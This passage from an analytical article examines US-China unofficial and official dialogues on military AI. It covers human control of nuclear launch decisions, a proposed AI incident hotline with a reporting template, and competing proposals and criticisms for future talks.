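The participants say one of these proposals reached an official text. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, said at the 2025 event that the two teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and that Biden and Xi then "endorsed this principle". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and credits the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement.

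The claim is plausible but difficult to prove, and it comes from people with a stake in the dialogue's success. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control in 2022, so Washington did not need Brookings to suggest it. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief at the time, and the idea may have passed from government into the dialogue as well as the other way. The unofficial talks more likely helped on the Chinese side, by giving experts who advise Beijing several years to examine the idea before American diplomats asked Xi to endorse it.

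The evidence that Xiao's proposal influenced the incident channel is weaker. On 3 September 2026, Xiao proposed that the two governments name emergency contact points for AI, and they announced the channel three weeks later. But a hotline is an obvious idea with a long history, and Reuters had reported in the spring that Trump's advisers wanted something similar.

Qi's proposal is more distinctive, so it would be easier to recognise in an official text. He would limit the channel to establishing whether an alarming event is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leave blame for later. Officials would fill in a short template giving the time of the event, the sector affected, signs of forgery, their confidence about who was responsible and the steps taken to contain it. If the Chinese army found an American AI agent in a hospital network, Washington could send most of that within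 an hour, before it knew exactly what had gone wrong.

Other proposals have made no official progress. Neither government has published a list of targets that AI weapons must not attack, although the dialogue took up that subject in its first years. Members of both delegations have also written papers on military AI, including Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, but these have had no visible effect on any official text.

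David Edelman, another American participant, told Brookings that governments keep "total deniability" over what Track 2 talks produce. This lets a Chinese expert explore an idea that a diplomat could not mention, but it is also Track 2's main weakness, because an American negotiator cannot later hold Beijing to that idea. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and she wants them protected so that joining a technical discussion does not cause them trouble with future travel.

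Other unofficial meetings run alongside the Brookings dialogue. While officials in Geneva failed to address each other's concerns in May 2024, American and Chinese experts held more detailed discussions in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Track 1.5 talks have focused less on AI. Officials from Chinese agencies met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing in August 2026, a month before Xi went to Washington. AI was on the agenda with trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), but the published summary does not mention military uses of AI.

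### How could the talks do better?

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a modest technical exchange in which specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test AI models and reduce the models' risks. Neither side would have to make concessions in return for the other's. The agenda would exclude export controls, open models and Chinese access to American systems, because any of these topics could lead to a repeat of the Geneva talks.

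The exchange would have a good chance of lasting because it would require so little of the governments, but it would also do little about weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander's opening list covers cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models. They don't want the talks to aim even at shared norms. Paul Triolo, an analyst they quote, wants the governments to agree on red lines for "autonomous military escalation", but MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too much for now.

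Experts at a Brookings event in October mostly favoured small steps. China Daily reported that Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework because the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data for it. Chan thought the November session could feasibly establish a regular dialogue and some way to communicate about incidents that cross borders.

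Stokes and Remler think military AI is "the most tractable issue" between the two countries, because both want to avoid an accidental war and few of their other interests overlap so closely. The CNAS proposal would start with military talks. Specialists would work out how human control of nuclear weapons applies in practice, and the two militaries would then discuss conventional cases, such as a collision between one country's autonomous drone ship and a ship from the other.

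The record gives them some support, because the only specific promise that Beijing and Washington have both published is about nuclear weapons. But Sun Chenghao thinks it is too early for substantive military talks. Beijing's habit of cutting off military contact and American limits on what officers may disclose would also get in the way. Stokes and Remler's example of a drone collision would be a sensible place to start, because officers could discuss it without describing their software.

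The Asia Society analysis calls for institutions on both sides that understand advanced AI and have the authority to act on what they learn. According to the analysis, the talks will likely take at least one to two years to produce a flexible set of arrangements, in which experts compare evaluations while diplomats and security officials provide political backing.

Capable agencies would make the talks more likely to survive a change of president. But if the governments wait for such agencies, they could have no channel when the first serious incident occurs. Xiao's proposal avoids this delay by having existing agencies name contact points now and build expertise later. For weapons, the governments may not need even that, because they could send officers to the talks.

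Sceptics doubt that China will keep its promises. Harding warns that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails" are unlikely to constrain China, and wants Washington to judge summits by what China does afterwards. He cites two agreements from May, pointing to China's slow purchases of American soybeans and a reported loss of confidence in a Boeing deal. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, accepts talks on AI safety but would tighten export controls at the same time.

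Harding's warning is persuasive for limits on battlefield weapons but weaker for the nuclear promise and the incident channel, which need little or no inspection. Stokes and Remler also reply that governments can talk without conceding anything. An American officer could use a meeting to tell the Chinese how the United States would respond if one of their drones fired on an American ship, and this would be useful even if China promised nothing in return.
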